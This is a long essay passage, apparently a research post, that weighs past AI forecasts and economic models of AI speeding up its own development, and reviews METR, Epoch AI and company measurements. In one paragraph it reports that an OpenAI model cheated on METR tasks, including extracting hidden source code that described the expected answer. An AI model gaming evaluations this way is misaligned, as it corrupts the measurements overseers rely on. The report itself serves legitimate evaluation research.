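| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | Not stated |

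Part of this spread comes from how people divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for one correct prediction out of two even though the only bold part of his forecast failed.

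Many of the predictions also depend on the same assumptions. If people don't take to displays that project images into the eye, every prediction that relies on such displays fails. Similarly, faster computers would make many predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software come true at once. The 105 statements about 2019 therefore amount to far fewer than 105 independent tests, and one wrong assumption may account for a good part of the 52%.

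The judges were another source of error. They were volunteers, mostly without special knowledge of the technologies, and some may not have known what was already on sale. They agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements, all of which they called false. Nobody has worked out what score an informed guesser would have got in 1999, so it's hard to say whether 42% is good. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for predictions this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself. Luu's scores for some other well-known futurists, 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon, suggest that futurists in general predict badly.

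With all these reservations, I think two findings survive.

 Every outside count puts Kurzweil below half, and his longer-range predictions did worse than his shorter-range ones.

Accuracy also seems to depend on the subject of a prediction, although Armstrong didn't publish scores by subject. A reader who had graded some of the predictions commented under *Assessing Kurzweil* that Kurzweil overestimates change in hardware and biology and does much better on software. As Kurzweil had predicted, by 2019 people used translation apps in ordinary conversation and software that transcribes speech, and neural networks were in wide use. But chips still used silicon instead of carbon nanotubes, and nobody had phone calls with three-dimensional images good enough to make the caller seem present, or a "fully convincing" virtual sense of touch.

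Some of the successful predictions were also easy to make. The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the statement that a human underclass would still exist. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong had told them to judge only accuracy and ignore how specific or trivial a statement was.

Predictions about medicine are the most relevant to the claim that AI will end disease and death, and their record is poor. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would grow by more than a year every year. Luu points out that life expectancy was then rising by only about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from about 2011 to 2029.

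A prediction that something will happen soon is wrong if the date is wrong, even if the development comes later. Kurzweil could still be defended as right about the developments and wrong only about the dates, and volunteers could test this by scoring the 2019 list again in 2029. He has predicted AGI for 2029 since 1999, and that date hasn't arrived yet.

### Human-level AI, about twenty years away

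Kurzweil is only one forecaster. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the 1950s. Sixty-two came from experts in AI or related fields, and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. Armstrong converted each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) predicted that human-level AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were probably arriving at their dates in much the same way as non-experts.

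A cynical explanation for why predictions cluster around twenty years away is that a date that close makes the predictor's work look important, but is far enough away that nobody can prove the predictor wrong during their career. Another popular theory is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data don't support the theory.

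They also had a more general reason to expect poor predictions. People become good at judgements when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody has had such feedback about human-level AI. If the remaining work is what they call grind, meaning a known amount of labour and money, people can estimate it fairly well, but not if it needs new insights. Many predictors argued that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, without showing that no new insight was needed.

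Fifteen failed predictions is a small sample, and Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence. Their result also counts against confident late dates as much as confident early ones. Unlike their predecessors, forecasters now have a series of increasingly capable systems to measure, so they can make predictions for the next year and then check them.

### Recent forecasts that have come due

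Some of these short-range forecasts failed. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year. *2025 in AI predictions* rates the prediction mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was also wrong. He had said he was willing to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

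Altman's near-term dates have been more accurate. He expected agents capable of real cognitive work in 2025, and they arrived, at least in programming. By September of that year, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Agents for everyday errands, such as booking a trip, struggled to find users. For 2026, Altman expected systems that can reach novel insights. If the reported AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up, he was clearly right. Armstrong and Sotala had used that problem as an example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict. Altman's tentative date for robots, 2027, hasn't arrived yet.

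This record is respectable, but the forecasts were easy to get right. Altman made them at most two years ahead, in loose terms such as "novel insights", and he could see what his company was working on. Their success is weak evidence for his claims about the 2030s. He also says that in 2023 he was much too optimistic about how fast AI would reorder the software industry.

*AI 2027* is a harder test because it makes numerical predictions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding completely in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

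The group graded its predictions for 2025 by pace. If a quantity doubles in a year when the scenario has it doubling in six months, the pace is 50%. Averaged across kinds of prediction, progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, though other ways of averaging give 75% or more. One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems. The group predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

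The group graded the scenario again in August 2026, and its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Some of this improvement may be because the group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss. The group also recorded some clear failures. The scenario has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened, and AI was less prominent in a survey of public concerns than the group had expected.

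The scenario also scored low on how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one author explained that this was mostly because they had overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario, and less because of slow growth since then. That overestimate is a serious problem for a forecast that depends on AI speeding up its own development.

The group calculates that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Both dates assume that events will follow the scenario's path, only more slowly. But the predictions graded so far are about things like benchmarks, revenue and computing power, and the predicted date for the step from automated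 coding to superintelligence hasn't arrived yet. The group is also grading its own predictions, although it deserves credit for publishing the ones it got wrong.

The same goes for *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. It predicts that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks that prediction as open because nobody had yet demonstrated AI doing research on its own from start to finish.

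### Forecasts that were too slow

Some predictions put events later than they actually happened. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as largely correct, and two of the exceptions it gives are events that came sooner than he predicted. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the best human chess player in 1998, and it happened in 1997.

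Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of the year, and the best system reached 81%. Yet they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also finds that forecasters overestimated benchmark progress, but concludes that the group as a whole shouldn't change its views much as a result. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the more aggressive benchmark forecasts. The results are awkward for both sides, because benchmark scores fell short of the forecasts while the higher revenue weakens the sceptics' common argument that AI does well on tests but has little practical value.

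Sceptics rarely give dates, so their predictions are harder to score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is an exception. It called *AI 2027* "way off" and predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pause training of its most capable models already makes the first prediction look doubtful. The second depends on what counts as meaningful, and can be checked at the end of 2027, when the *AI 2027* scenario has superintelligence arriving.

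## What models of self-improving AI imply

Most forecasts of superintelligence by about 2030 assume that AI will speed up its own development. Chalmers's argument doesn't settle whether it will, because each machine in his series could design a better one even if the gains kept shrinking. Economists have a standard way to study this problem because every field of research faces a version of it. Earlier discoveries give researchers better tools, but the easy discoveries run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, and Forethought's researchers use a related model.

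### When progress speeds up

Let S stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. If a new training method gets the same result with half the computing, S has doubled. By Cunningham and colleagues' count, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings. The model is:

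growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At λ = 0.6, twice the effort gives about 1.5 times the progress. β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the rate for the same effort.

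As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire or buy more. If AI does the research, better software also raises R, because the same chips can run more copies of the AI researcher. If R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate becomes c × S^(λ−β). Each doubling of S then comes faster than the last if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the research.

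The table takes λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months, and varies only β.

| β | r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 12 months | 9.1 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 12 months | 18 months | 31 months | 16.7 years |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 15 years. Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must fail before then. The first ten doublings take seven and a half years instead of ten, and someone living through the first few might not notice that anything had changed. Acceleration therefore requires r > 1, but r would have to be well above 1, or the start very fast, to produce what most people would call an explosion.

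Ten doublings of software efficiency (S) make the same AI about a thousand times cheaper to train, which isn't the same as making it a thousand times more intelligent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI systems into a single score, gives a rough way to convert efficiency into capability. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling adds about 4.5 points, so ten add about 45, nearly three times the gap between two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. That would be a very large gain, but nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get.

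### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio, r, can be estimated when software improves at a steady rate. Research effort must then be growing just fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find, so r equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1, exactly on the boundary. They choose 3 for efficiency from a wide range of published estimates. Keeping their figure for research effort and putting in the other estimates they list gives very different answers:

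| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining (the first stage of training, mostly on text) of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.1 |

The figure for growth in research effort is uncertain too. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from doubling to tripling each year, and some of those staff aren't researchers. If effort had only doubled each year while efficiency tripled, r would be about 1.6. More recently, the figure may underestimate growth in effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run its own coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing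 much faster than before and software isn't improving correspondingly faster, r is now lower than it was historically.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September 2026 through GovAI, an AI governance research centre, cites a higher estimate. Its historical data on three subfields of AI research put r at about 1.2 to 1.9, according to 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. These are central estimates, so the true values could lie outside that range. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and Microsoft's chief scientific officer also signed in a personal capacity.

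Thorstad makes the best-known philosophical case that returns to research will diminish. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. His main example from computing is Moore's law. Chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but by the end the semiconductor industry needed about 18 times as much research effort to maintain that pace. He adds that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself.

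Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, which in the model means that β is above zero. But r can still be above 1, as it is in his own example. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or more than 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. If chips had been able to do semiconductor research, and research effort had grown in proportion to their transistor counts, progress would have sped up dramatically. The value of r may well be lower for software, but the argument from diminishing returns depends on how fast they diminish, and Thorstad gives no figure for AI software.

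I would put little weight on any single value of r, because the evidence is consistent with a value somewhat below 1 or near 2. The historical average also may not last, since r should fall as software approaches the limits set by the laws of computing.

### From thousands of researchers to millions

The worked example began with a doubling time of 12 months, which assumes that research doesn't suddenly speed up when AI takes it over. Forethought's model, presented in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), drops that assumption. In this model, the course of events depends on the initial jump in speed, the returns to later research (r), and how far software is from its limits. The model also allows for diminishing returns to researchers working in parallel. The paper builds on an earlier one by Daniel Eth and Davidson, which argued from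 estimates of r that a software intelligence explosion is plausible.

The initial jump could be very large. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced models, and GovAI says that full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because anyone with enough chips can copy an AI researcher. If research needed only labour and the workforce grew a thousandfold, progress at λ = 0.6 would be 1,000^0.6, or about 63, times as fast. Duplicated work accounts for the large gap between 63 and 1,000. The speedup could be smaller still if some steps have to happen one after another, since a million researchers can't start an experiment whose design depends on a result that hasn't come in. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research.

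According to 董, the 22 authors estimate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if returns stay near their historical level. This is believable only if automation immediately brings a large jump in the pace of progress. With λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months, a tenfold increase in pace would take over 13 years at r = 1.2 and five years at r = 1.9. To get there in a year and a half, the first doubling would have to take about six weeks at r = 1.2, or three and a half months at r = 1.9.

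### Computing power as a bottleneck

The thousandfold workforce would be much less useful if research also needs something AI can't copy. For AI research, the obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate suggesting that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

Call research labour A and experimental computing B, and suppose that the two combine like this:

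research effort = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

With A and B both at 1, effort is 1. Doubling the labour raises effort to 1.33, and ten times the labour raises it to 1.82. If A becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and effort is 1/0.5, or 2. Extra labour can at most double effort, because the researchers share a fixed supply of chips.

In the feedback model, doubling R at λ = 0.6 makes progress about 1.5 times faster. So the same thousandfold workforce speeds up progress 63-fold if only labour matters, but only about 1.5-fold if this formula holds and the stock of chips stays fixed. The feedback also dies out, because once labour is abundant, further improvements in S add almost nothing to R, while ideas keep getting harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of S then takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, although r is still 1.2.

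The objection partly holds even at the start, before labour is abundant. When A and B are equal, 1% more labour gives only 0.5% more research effort, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2.

Bottlenecks can also occur within the software. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that suit it and progress then stalls on the others. Some parts also have low ceilings. If the code that runs a calculation on a chip already uses 50% of what the chip can do, it can become at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The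 robot makes a big difference while there is fruit within its reach. Similarly, an agent's fast progress in its first hour is poor evidence of how much it can eventually improve the algorithm.

One reply to the computing objection is to dispute the formula. If effort were the square root of labour × computing, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would raise effort about 32 times, and there would be no ceiling. Which formula is closer to the truth depends on how easily labour can substitute for computing. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025, using changes in the relative price of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. A direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress, but that would be expensive. A cheaper alternative would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with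 twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

A second reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If S doubles and every experiment then needs half the computing, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many experiments, so A and B rise together and the bottleneck disappears. This works for experiments of a fixed size, but it fails if researchers can only learn what they need from experiments nearly as large as the best current models, because those models keep growing. Nobody outside the companies seems to know which kind of experiment matters more.

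Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some new methods work well only with a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training computing (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and software efficiency (A). If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases. They also give another explanation for the finding. Companies' computing has grown rapidly, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have looked for other methods and found them.

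The last reply is that companies can use what AI earns to buy more chips, as Altman expects. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models this economic loop together with the research loop, and finds that the two reinforce each other, so growth can become explosive even if neither loop would be strong enough alone. But construction and finance limit how fast the economic loop can run. Factories take time to build, investors may lose patience, and local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This loop could matter a great deal by 2036, but it can't compress years of progress into weeks.

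The 22 authors accept that an intelligence explosion may not happen. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists three possible obstacles from their paper: limited hardware, work that is hard to automate fully, and diminishing returns to research. GovAI says preliminary evidence suggests the feedback loop could overcome obstacles such as the last two. Limited hardware seems to me the most serious, because a company can't overcome it by running more copies of its AI.

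### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The simple model assumes that doubling S doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with quantities that companies could measure. They ask when there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case where capability becomes infinite in finite time. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

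r × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They set the first number at 1. They estimate the third at 6.5 from the historical relationship between computing and ECI scores, assuming that better software helps in the same way as more computing. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must make research about 15% more productive.

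They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the gain so far. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for an intermediate model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the 15% threshold. On these numbers, AI is speeding up AI research, but not by enough for the process to sustain its own acceleration.

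The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also needs computing, so making people faster at their tasks speeds it up by less. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would come to only about 4% a point.

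The threshold is just as uncertain. It falls as r rises, and at r = 1.9, the top of the range that the 22 authors cite, it is only about 8%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, so the same calculation would show an acceleration already under way, though it still wouldn't with a twofold productivity gain. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, and the authors think the effect has probably been growing, since recent models help researchers much more than early ones did.

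Two co-authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right to me. The calculation is useful mainly because it identifies what to measure, and its result could change with the next few models.

An acceleration in AI research might not soon spread to medicine or the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer at once, as in software and mathematics, so they think an acceleration in such areas is more likely in the near term than a general one. AI might then solve famous problems in mathematics while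 making slow progress in messier fields. Gains could spill over into those fields if, for example, a narrow system found a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples. The expectation that an intelligence explosion would bring cures depends on such spillovers, and the models don't show that they will happen.

### Whether fast growth would last

Thorstad's main doubt is whether any acceleration would last. He quotes a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called hyperbolic. World population appeared to grow this way for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 paper projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

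The same caution applies to r, because researchers estimate it from a limited stretch of progress and then apply it to many doublings that nobody has seen. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the two leading philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion, Chalmers's and Bostrom's.

Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he notes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were all still available. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's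 contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers.

Bostrom divides the problem much as the economists do. In his formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into it (optimisation power) divided by the difficulty of improving it further (recalcitrance). He gives reasons why the difficulty might stay low. For example, after researchers had simulated the first human brain on a computer, they might quickly find ways to simplify the simulation and run it faster. Thorstad finds this plausible but thinks it shows only that some early gains would be quick. Bostrom himself expects returns on such improvements to diminish.

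I think Thorstad has the stronger case. Neither argument shows that rapid growth would last through many rounds of improvement. His objection that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power is also sound. Transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, he is arguing against the prospect of machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and some advocates envision much less, such as Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The economic models also avoid part of the objection because they use research effort and computing costs, which don't require a scale of intelligence.

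### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an intelligence explosion would happen within one project or across the economy. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, over weeks or hours instead of years. Hanson also thought machine intelligence could transform growth, perhaps until the world economy doubled in weeks or months, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, as it did after farming and industry spread.

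Yudkowsky's main reason was that self-improvement differs from every earlier kind of progress. Evolution made better brains and people made better tools, but the brains didn't redesign evolution and the tools didn't redesign the human brain. An AI that rewrites itself would be improving the very system that makes the improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers slightly less than one more on average and grows exponentially if it triggers slightly more. He therefore thought the process was unlikely to run at a pace people could comfortably follow. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to an enormous difference in what the species could do.

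Hanson objected that this theory had never been tested. He preferred ideas that economists had already used successfully to explain past growth. On that evidence, progress comes from many small innovations by different people, who copy and trade with one another, and no single team can do without the others. He expected AI to need a huge amount of accumulated knowledge, which a small project couldn't produce alone.

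The threshold in the chain-reaction comparison is the same as r = 1 in the feedback model. But the model doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that there is little middle ground. With r = 1.2 and no initial jump, progress accelerates over a decade or more. For a change within weeks, r would have to be much higher, or automation would have to multiply research effort without running short of computing power.

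Events so far have mostly matched Hanson's view of who would be involved. The leading systems learned from an immense body of human writing, they cost billions of dollars to develop, and several companies have models of similar ability. But people did most of the research during this period. A company with a fully automated research workforce would depend much less on outside ideas, and the 22 authors warn that a small lead could then become a decisive advantage for one company or country, according to InfoCom. If progress became ten times faster, a rival six months behind the leader would trail by as much progress as now takes five years.

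## What measurements of current AI systems show

If AI were starting to speed up its own development, the pace of AI progress should be rising. Two outside organisations have measured that pace long enough to show a trend. METR measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI companies also publish figures about their own research, but outsiders can rarely check these figures.

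### How long a task AI can complete

A system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. A simplified version of the curve is:

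chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time a task takes a human and h is the horizon. A system with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. METR estimates the steepness of the real curve from the data. The 80% horizon, which in this example is a quarter as long, is more relevant to anyone who needs reliable work. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, and the AI itself can take much less time.

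In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023) at three and a half minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour, and GPT-5 (August 2025) at just over three and a half hours. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested a month later, reached at least 16 hours.

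In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks, by the end of 2027 if it doubled every four months, but only about 150 hours, or four working weeks, if it doubled every 196 days.

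METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. When a system completes nearly all the tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but provide little evidence of how long.

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), an OpenAI model, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to exploit bugs or break a task's rules. Counting these attempts as failures gives a shorter time horizon than counting them as successes, and neither choice gives a clean measure of ability.

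On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. It also reports the update's findings that some abilities are still growing exponentially and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

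### A steady rise since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from different benchmarks, so it relies less on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

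Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The rate has since held steady at 14 or 15 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives a slightly higher rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

A steady rise on this index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. When the index rises 14 points a year and time horizons double three times a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. The same progress therefore appears as a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and a steep curve on a chart of time horizons. An explosion would bend Epoch AI's line upwards, and it has hardly bent since 2024.

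### How much research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", with people supervising. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic reported this figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The index can also rise without research getting faster, if Claude takes over tasks that weren't delaying the research. As of August, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research.

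Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, it was 1.9 times as fast. METR's staff had examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed employees.

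METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. 80% of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9-fold figure is about 0.7, which would mean AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff guesses in informal polls were far higher, at up to 12 times, but METR treated them as very weak evidence. The researchers METR interviewed mostly used Claude as an assistant and said fully autonomous contributions still played a small part.

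The study is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't examine the evidence behind it. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most useful evidence, saying it could help other developers. METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

Epoch AI's nearly straight line doesn't rule out that one company doubled its pace. The acceleration may be much clearer when the data include unreleased models, an explanation Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Epoch AI also tracks the best model from any company, so a company that had fallen behind could double its own pace by catching up without changing the overall trend. Even a real doubling wouldn't show that the process can sustain itself.

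OpenAI publishes more detail than Anthropic. According to OpenAI figures reported by iXBT, its coding agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents now do better on the longer tasks than they did on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they can handle at a 23% success rate has more than doubled. That length is still only a few hours, far below the 16 hours METR measured on its own tasks.

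OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team of 60 with agents is worth as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents multiply the value of each person by about 1.7. This is in line with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported to METR, but both figures are only opinions. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agent use in October cost about $2,400 a day.

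The technology writer Ramez Naam considers the gap between tests and real work the main finding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while work inside OpenAI and Google is much messier. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicts. He concludes that forecasts based on those curves are badly misleading.

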